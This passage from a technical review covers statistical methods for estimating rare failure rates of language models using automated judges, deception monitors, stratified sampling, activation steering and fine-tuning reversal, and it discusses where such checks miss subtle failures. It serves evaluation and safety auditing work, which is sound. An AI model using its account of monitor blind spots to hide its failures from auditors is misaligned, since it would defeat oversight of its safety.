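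Knowing the error rates would make even the judge with false alarms very useful. But if the fixed values are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data does not remove. For small errors and plentiful verdicts, it is roughly:

bias ≈ −[θ × (error in c) + (1 − θ) × (error in f)] / (c − f)

When the failure rate θ is 0.001, an error in the false-alarm rate matters 999 times as much as an equal error in the catch rate. With a million verdicts, assuming a false-alarm rate of 1.05% instead of 1% would lower the estimate by about 0.0009, nearly the whole failure rate. Assuming a catch rate of 55% instead of 50% would lower it by only about 0.0001. Shen and colleagues therefore stress the need for accurate limits on false alarms when evaluating models that rarely fail.

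They judge estimates by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. This measure can favor an estimate unsuitable for a safety claim. Suppose the judge raises no false alarms and the auditors assume it catches 80% of failures when it really catches 50%. Their estimate would be about 0.0006 in almost every audit, well below the true rate of 0.001. Its mean squared error would still be more than 40% below the large-sample figure for the tuned estimate, because it hardly varies.

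Shen and colleagues derive the limits on c and f from the human labels, using 75% credible intervals. Each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true value, if we assume before seeing the labels that all values are equally likely. The intervals are wide when there are few labels. With one caught and one missed failure, the interval for c runs from 0.22 to 0.78.

The interval for f causes a problem, however, when the judge has no false alarms. If the judge flags none of the 1,998 good answers, an interval that leaves out equal probability at each end runs from about 0.00007 to 0.001, which excludes the true value of zero. The method would then have to treat at least 67 of the judge's 500 correct flags as false alarms, which would lower the estimated failure rate by about 7%. The upper end is twice the flag rate, so the interval wouldn't rule out that every flag is false.

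On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the tuned estimate and similar methods. A 9% reduction is roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. A version that also grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and more than 30% on SafeRLHF. Its reductions were largest when labels were scarce.

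These savings are useful for ordinary evaluations but far smaller than the gains possible with known error rates. Intervals derived from the same human labels add no outside information about the judge. The authors note that their theory doesn't cover using the labels twice in this way.

### Borrowing error rates from another model or benchmark

Auditors could estimate the judge's error rates from outside data, such as a benchmark with many failures or another model's answers. If the judge raised no false alarms, 100 labelled failures from such a source would be enough to estimate its catch rate to within about five percentage points. The standard error of the corrected failure rate would then be about 0.0001, which would take more than 80,000 random human labels to match.

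The Rogan–Gladen correction can use labelled data in which failures are more common than in the answers under evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased in large samples in this case, provided the judge has the same error rates in both sets. Prediction-powered estimates don't, because they correct for the average difference between human and judge labels, which depends on how common failures are. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues fixed the true accuracy of the evaluated answers at 50% and varied the accuracy in the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased across that range.

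But the simulation held the judge's error rates constant. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested whether real judges' error rates also stay constant. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores.

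On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The corrected scores made it appear 33.0 points less accurate with Mistral Large as the judge and 21.8 points less accurate with Gemma 4. Both 95% intervals were entirely below zero, so the results looked conclusive.

The judges' error rates on the two models explain most of this. In the next table, a failure is reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

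| Judge | Model under evaluation | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 1.2% |
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 12B | 34.8% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.3% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 12B | 43.5% | 25.4% |

Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's good answers but very few of Qwen's. Correcting Gemma 3's accuracy with Qwen's false-alarm rate therefore counted many good answers as failures. With Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected accuracy was 24%, while the true accuracy was 77%.

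Correcting both models' scores with the same c and f can't fix a wrong ranking. The corrected difference between the models is the difference in their flag rates divided by c − f, so as long as c is greater than f, the model with more flags always appears worse. In biology, Gemma 3's uncorrected scores were 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen's, and dividing by c − f nearly tripled the first gap and nearly doubled the second.

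Using separate error rates for each model avoided the false certainty but made the Rogan–Gladen intervals too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered estimates with labels from both models correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead, but they put its advantage at 13 to 15 points, about three times the true size.

The same reversal could happen with rare failures and no false alarms. Suppose an older model fails on 0.10% of answers and the judge catches 80% of its failures. A newer model fails on 0.15%, but its failures are subtler and the judge catches 40%. The judge then flags 0.08% of the older model's answers and 0.06% of the newer model's. If the auditors divide both flag rates by the older model's catch rate, the newer model appears to fail on 0.075% of answers, half its true rate.

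Fiedler proposes measuring c − f separately for each model and checking whether it differs. This check would have clearly shown the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the differences in c − f were not statistically significant. In mathematics, the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, again with intervals that excluded zero, although the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points.

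The check would be even less sensitive in an audit of rare failures. If the false-alarm rate rose from zero to one in 2,000, c − f would fall only from 0.5 to 0.4995. An auditor who still assumed no false alarms would estimate a failure rate of 0.002, twice the true rate.

Borrowing a cautious minimum catch rate is safer than borrowing exact error rates. The limit p/c₀ needs no false-alarm rate, because false alarms can only raise it. It remains valid as long as the judge catches at least c₀ of the new model's failures. The catch rate could fall below c₀ if the new model fails in ways the judge doesn't recognize, and two labelled failures would be too few to reveal this. For example, if c₀ were 20%, a judge that caught exactly that share would miss both labelled failures 64% of the time, while one that caught only 10% would miss both 81% of the time.

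## Sampling plans that spend human labels on what the judge flags

So far, the human reviewers have labelled a random sample. In the running example with a 1% false-alarm rate (c = m = 0.5, f = 0.01), only about 21 of their 2,000 labels fall on flagged answers, although flagged answers contain half of all failures. Because the judge's verdicts cost little, the auditors can collect all million first and use them to choose which answers people should read.

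### Two groups, each with its own sample

The simplest plan divides the answers into those the judge flags and those it passes. Reviewers label k answers chosen at random from the flagged group and n − k from the passed group. The estimate weights each group's failure share by the size of the group:

estimate = p × (failure share among labelled flagged answers) + (1 − p) × (failure share among labelled passed answers)

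This estimate is unbiased for any judge and any split fixed in advance, as long as both groups get some labels. A poor split only makes it less precise.

With a million verdicts, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two failure shares. For the flagged group, p × precision is θc and p × (1 − precision) is (1 − θ)f. The passed group works the same way, which gives:

variance = θ(1 − θ) × [cf/k + m(1 − f)/(n − k)]

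The variance is lowest when each group gets labels in proportion to the square root of its term:

k/(n − k) = √(cf) / √(m(1 − f))

This is a case of Neyman allocation, a classical survey rule that Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, apply to AI evaluation. It gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its human labels. Putting the best split back into the variance gives:

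label gain = 1/(√(m(1 − f)) + √(cf))² ≈ 1/(√m + √(cf))²

The failure rate θ has cancelled out. The gain at the best split is also never below 1, whatever the judge's error rates.

In the running example, the best split puts about 180 labels on flagged answers and the other 1,820 or so on unflagged ones. At a precision of 4.8%, the flagged group includes about nine failures, and the unflagged group includes about one. The gain is 1.65 by the approximate formula and 1.67 by the exact one, compared with 1.02 from tuning a random sample. The next table shows the results for other splits.

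| Labels on flagged answers | Caught failures found | Missed failures found | Label gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (as in a random sample) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.61 |
| 183 (best split) | 8.7 | 0.9 | 1.67 |
| 400 | 19 | 0.8 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1,500 | 71 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

The number of failures found is a poor measure of a sampling plan. If 1,500 labels went to flagged answers, reviewers would find about 71 failures, but the estimate would be only half as efficient as one from a random sample, because reviewers would label too few of the answers the judge passed.

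The auditors can choose a good split without knowing the judge's error rates precisely. When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate is close to the flag rate, which they can measure. If they guessed a catch rate anywhere from 20% to 80%, they would put between 96 and 335 labels on flagged answers, and the gain would still be at least 1.60.

### What changes for judges with many false alarms

With c = 0.5 and f = 0.01, the tuned gain fell from 1.64 to 1.002 as the failure rate dropped from one in ten to one in 10,000. The two-group gain is 1.67 at all of those rates. False alarms still lower the gain, which would be 2 without them, but they no longer remove nearly all of the judge's value.

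This changes which judges are useful. The next table compares the three real judges considered earlier, assuming their measured error rates would hold in an audit with θ = 0.001 and 2,000 human labels. The last column gives the exact 95% upper limit on the rate of missed failures, θm, if reviewers find none among the passed answers they label.

| Judge | Tuned gain | Two-group gain | Labels on flagged answers | Limit on missed failures |
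|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in *SARSteer* (c = 98.4%, f = 13.7%) | 1.006 | 4.3 | 1,513 | 0.0053 |
| OpenAI's deception monitor (c = 84%, f at most 2.1%) | 1.03 | 3.6 | 503 | 0.0020 |
| Classifier in *Reasoning's Razor* (c = 40%, f = 1%) | 1.015 | 1.4 | 152 | 0.0016 |

The judge in *SARSteer* goes from the least useful of the three with a random sample to the most useful when people label the outputs the judge flags, because it misses so few failures.

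However, its best split leaves only 487 labels for passed answers, and it relies on a catch rate measured on another set of answers. If the judge caught only half the failures in the audit, the same split would give a gain of 0.54, so the 2,000 labels would be worth about 1,070 random ones. The auditors would probably not notice, because the 487 passed answers would contain only about 0.3 missed failures on average. A cautious auditor would plan for a lower catch rate than the one measured on the benchmark and keep more labels for passed answers.

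### Missed failures are as hard to find as before

Sampling flagged answers more heavily lets reviewers measure how many flags are right with few labels, but it doesn't help them find the failures the judge passed. The gain therefore still cannot exceed 1/m. In the running example, the answers the judge passed account for about 91% of the remaining variance.

The normal interval also remains unreliable. In about 40% of audits, none of the 1,817 labelled answers that the judge passed would be failures. A typical interval in those audits would run from about 0.0002 to 0.0008, below the true rate of 0.001. Overall coverage would be about 67%, close to the coverage for the judge without false alarms.

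An exact upper limit avoids this problem but loses the gain. With no failures found among the passed answers, the limit on missed failures alone is about 3/n, or 0.0016 here. The auditors must also allow for uncertainty in the flagged group. If they split the permitted 5% error into 0.5% for that group and 4.5% for the passed one, the two exact limits add up to about 0.0036 on average. That is higher than the average limit of 0.0031 from 2,000 random human labels, so two-group sampling would give this developer a weaker safety claim despite a better estimate of the failure rate.

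### Graded scores and confident misses

A yes-or-no verdict treats all passed answers alike. Many judges can also give a score, such as a probability of failure, and a missed failure may score just below the threshold for a flag. Auditors can then group the passed answers by score and label a larger share of those near the threshold.

The gain formula extends to any number of groups. For each group, multiply its share of all failures by its share of all good answers and take the square root. Then:

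label gain = 1/(sum of these square roots)²

The gain is large when failures and good answers mostly fall into different groups. This would happen in the running example if 80% of the missed failures had scores that only about 5% of good answers reach.

| Group | Share of failures | Share of good answers | Best number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50% | 1% | 273 |
| Passed with a suspicious score | 40% | 5% | 545 |
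| Passed with an ordinary score | 10% | 94% | 1,182 |

The gain is 3.7, above the maximum of 2 for yes-or-no verdicts, because the score reveals most of the failures that the verdict misses.

But suppose the judge gives missed failures the same scores as typical good answers. The middle group then contains only 2.5% of failures instead of 40%, and dividing the passed answers does not help. An auditor who expected an informative score and used the split in the table would get a gain of 1.26, less than the 1.67 from ignoring the score. The reviewers would have read 545 suspicious answers instead of more answers from the group that contained almost all the missed failures.

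Real data suggest that hidden failures are somewhat predictable, but much less so than in the table. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sampled five answers to each of 5,694 safety prompts from two small models. They trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of the prompts to predict which of those with no observed failure would fail at least once in 150 further answers. The top-ranked tenth contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B. If a judge's score concentrated missed failures to the same degree, it would raise the gain in the running example from 1.67 to only about 1.7.

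An automated judge labelled the failures in that study, with a recall of 76% against one author's ratings of 200 answers. A ranking trained on such labels learns to find failures like those the judge already recognizes, which may not be the ones an auditor is missing.

### Stratified and active versions of prediction-powered inference

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, brought this kind of grouping to prediction-powered inference. They tune a separate weight λ for each group's estimate, then combine the estimates. They prove that grouping never increases the large-sample variance when labels are allocated in proportion to group size.

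The best split depends on human labels that the auditors don't yet have, so Fisch and colleagues approximate it from the judge's stated confidence. On a dataset of summaries rated for faithfulness to their sources, 300 human labels with this method gave about the same interval width as 600 without a judge. The coverage guarantee holds only in large samples.

For continuous scores, they formed ten groups of equal size. When failures are rare, equal-sized groups would lose much of the advantage. In the running example, the top tenth of answers would combine the 1% that the judge flags with nine times as many that it passes, and the gain would fall from 1.67 to 1.31 if the scores carried no information beyond the flag. A separate group for flagged answers, however small, would work better. Shen and colleagues also use equal-sized confidence groups in the stratified version of their maximum-likelihood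 method.

Active inference, introduced by Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, makes the choice separately for each answer. The method gives every answer x its own probability π(x) of being labelled and divides each correction by that probability:

estimate = average over all answers of [judge label + (human label − judge label)/π(x) if labelled]

An answer without a human label contributes only its judge label. When π(x), the probability of sending an answer for human labelling, is the same for every answer, the estimate is the plain prediction-powered one. The variance is lowest when π(x) is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that answer. In experiments on surveys, census data and proteins, active inference saved more than 80% of the labels that standard methods needed in the best case.

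But their default rule for yes-or-no outcomes doesn't suit rare failures. It sets π(x) in proportion to the judge's uncertainty, 2 × min(s, 1 − s), where s is the predicted probability of failure. If s is always below one half, π(x) is proportional to s, but the best rule is proportional to √s. An answer with a 1% chance of failure would be 100 times as likely to get a label as one with a 0.01% chance, when it should be only ten times as likely. With perfectly calibrated scores, the variance is about the same as with random sampling. In the running example, the default rule would put half the labels on flagged answers. The first table in this section gives a gain of 1.00 for that split.

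Overconfident scores cause a more serious problem. Suppose the judge's scores for some passed answers are so confident that reviewers label those answers at a tenth of the usual rate. If a reviewer finds a failure among them, the correction gets ten times the usual weight and adds 0.005 to the estimate, five times the true failure rate. In most audits, reviewers would find no such failure, and the estimate would be too low.

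Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, mix the active rule with uniform sampling to limit how much any one correction can count. If half the labels are assigned uniformly at random, every answer keeps at least half the chance of being labelled that it would have under uniform sampling, so no correction can count more than twice as much as it would there. On a US post-election survey with a poorly trained predictor, active sampling was less efficient than uniform sampling, while the mixture was more efficient than either.

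The method estimates where the predictor makes errors and uses that estimate to choose the mixture. The claim that it is never worse than uniform sampling again applies to large samples. An auditor who has seen the judge miss only one failure can't estimate that error pattern and would have to set the mixture in advance.

### How the plans compare in practice

Liu and colleagues tested these plans on three datasets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against cited evidence. They hid the human labels, revealed only those each plan selected, and compared the estimates with the results from all the human labels.

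Dividing answers into ten groups by judge score captured most of the useful information in the scores. After this grouping, even the best possible linear correction using the scores reduced mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Shifting human labels toward the groups where the judge's scores were uncertain had much larger effects, both good and bad. It reduced error for 13 of the 19 systems, and the effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

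The largest increase came from confident scores. For one system, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top-scoring group were supported, but people agreed with it on only 77% of them. The plan cut that group's human labels from 25 to five. When the researchers made the judge's probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests, and when they made them less extreme, it fell in 20.

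A pilot sample can show where the judge is wrong and so help set the split, but when the researchers simply pooled the pilot and later labels, 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. In an audit of rare failures, auditors would also learn very little from the pilot, because a random sample of 400 labels would contain an average of 0.2 missed failures.

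Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten score groups and labelling each in proportion to its size. That is sensible for outcomes as common as theirs. For rare failures, proportional sampling with the yes-or-no judge in the running example gives the same 1.02 gain as an ordinary tuned estimate, because all of the additional gain comes from labelling flagged answers at a higher rate than the rest.

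### Making failures more common before labelling

All these plans choose among answers that the model has already produced. Importance sampling instead takes answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often. Reviewers label these answers, and the auditors multiply each failure by a weight that undoes the alteration:

estimate = average of [failure label × (probability of the answer under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)]

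Suppose the altered model fails on 20% of answers, and every kind of failure is 200 times as likely as in the original model. A sample of 1,000 answers then contains about 200 failures. Weighting each by 1/200 gives an estimate of 0.001 for the original model's failure rate, with a standard error of about 0.00006. Matching that precision with random answers from the original model would take about 250,000 human labels.

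The limit of 1/m doesn't apply here, because people can read every answer in the altered sample and no judge is needed. But the method can still miss failures that the alteration doesn't make more common. Suppose the alteration makes only half of the failures more common and leaves the rest at their original rate of 0.0005. About 61% of samples of 1,000 would contain none of the unaffected failures, and the estimate would then be about 0.0005, half the true rate. If the alteration instead made those failures ten times rarer, only about 5% of samples would contain one, and that single failure would add 0.01 to the estimate.

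Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the altered model by activation steering, which adds a vector to the original model's internal activations to push its answers toward harmful content. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can mix the steered model's predictions with the original model's or switch back to the original model partway through an answer. They choose the settings on a subset of the prompts.

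They tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 steered answers agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. An automated judge labelled the answers, so its errors carry over into these estimates unless people label the answers instead.

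These probabilities are for individual prompts, whereas a failure rate averages over all the prompts that users send. One model had an estimated probability of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the researchers reworded the request without trying to evade the model's safeguards, the probability rose to 19% for the most harmful of 25 versions. An auditor would therefore need a representative sample of prompts as well as a precise estimate for each one.

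In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt a related technique that physicists have long used to study rare events. It starts from an ordinary answer, cuts it at some point and has the model rewrite the rest. Whether the new version replaces the old one depends on a numerical score, so repeated rewrites drift toward extreme answers. The researchers combine runs with different strengths of drift to estimate how often such answers normally occur.

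They demonstrated the technique on a small model trained on children's stories, measuring how often its text was unusually hard to read. For safety failures, the score would probably have to come from a judge. The technique would then not make failures that the judge confidently rates as good any more common, so it would share the weakness of graded sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) moves the search into the model's internal activations. It uses multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. The ideal version is unbiased, but the paper's version samples from a fitted approximation to the activations, so any mismatch with the real activations can bias the estimate.

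### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Developers often make failures rare by fine-tuning a model on safe examples. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use that change in reverse. Their method needs two versions of the model, one before and one after some fine-tuning, and has three steps:

1. **Amplify.** For each possible next token, compute how much the fine-tuning changed its log-probability. Then reverse the change by an adjustable amount α. At α = −1 the result is the fine-tuned model, at α = 0 it is the earlier version, and above 0 it goes beyond the earlier version toward more failures.
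2. **Locate.** Generate unlabelled answers at several values of α and measure how far their distribution has moved from the earlier version's. Use this to choose an amplification at which failures should be common but not yet close to 100%.
3. **Estimate.** Label 1,024 new answers at that setting. Their failure rate gives one point on a curve, and the token probabilities of the failures give the curve's slope. Follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the two original models.

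The main example is a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers fine-tuned to compare secret tokens securely. An insecure comparison can leak information through its running time. Two thousand ordinary answers typically contain no failure. With amplification at α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, and these were enough to estimate both models' rates. Counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand answers.

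Of 41 failure-rate estimates compared with direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. Twenty-nine came from short expressions like the token comparison and 12 from complete functions in a coding benchmark. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4 for both groups. By comparison, if one in 10,000 answers failed, an auditor who labelled 1,024 ordinary answers would find no failures about 90% of the time.

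The same 1,024 labels also allow an importance-sampling estimate, which doesn't require fitting a straight line. On short expressions, where failures take a single form, this reweighting worked about as well as extrapolation. An alternative version that first used labels to choose the amplification was more accurate, typically off by a factor of 1.19, but it needed about four times as many labels in total.

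Reweighting sometimes failed badly on complete functions, which can be wrong in several ways. The next table shows five of the 12 results, each as the estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is perfect. "Coverage" is the share of directly observed failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Task and version | Direct failure rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting, same labels | Reweighting, with labelled pilot |
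|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later version | 0.00012 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| File conversion, later version | 0.00010 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| File conversion, latest version | 0.00008 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Encryption, earlier version | 0.0039 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Signing-key size, earlier version | 0.0072 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

In the first row, reweighting gave about one-eightieth of the true rate. Its 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, because a bootstrap cannot account for kinds of failure that the sample doesn't contain. The same collapse occurs when a random sample contains no missed failure.

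The file-conversion task suggests how such gaps arise. The researchers had trained the model to use a safe function for loading files. In every directly observed failure of the later two versions, the model used the safe function but didn't handle a resulting error. Reversing the fine-tuning mainly brings back unsafe loading, but these versions no longer failed that way. Amplification may therefore be least reliable just after a successful fix, when the remaining failures differ from the ones the developer removed.

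Extrapolation works better because it uses the amplified failures only to measure how quickly the failure rate changes. But its estimate was five times too high for the earlier encryption model, where the line fit poorly. On another task, its estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high for the two versions. The method now gives no estimate in such cases because it rejects any sample in which more than half the answers fail, but the researchers added that rule only after collecting the direct counts for this task.

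The evidence covers one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The answers were labelled by a parser or executable tests, so the results don't show how the method would work with fallible judges. The method's developers suggest comparing the two estimates as a check. The estimates differ by a factor of 100 in the first row of the table, which is a clear warning. For the latest file-conversion version, they differ by only a factor of three, even though both are far too low.
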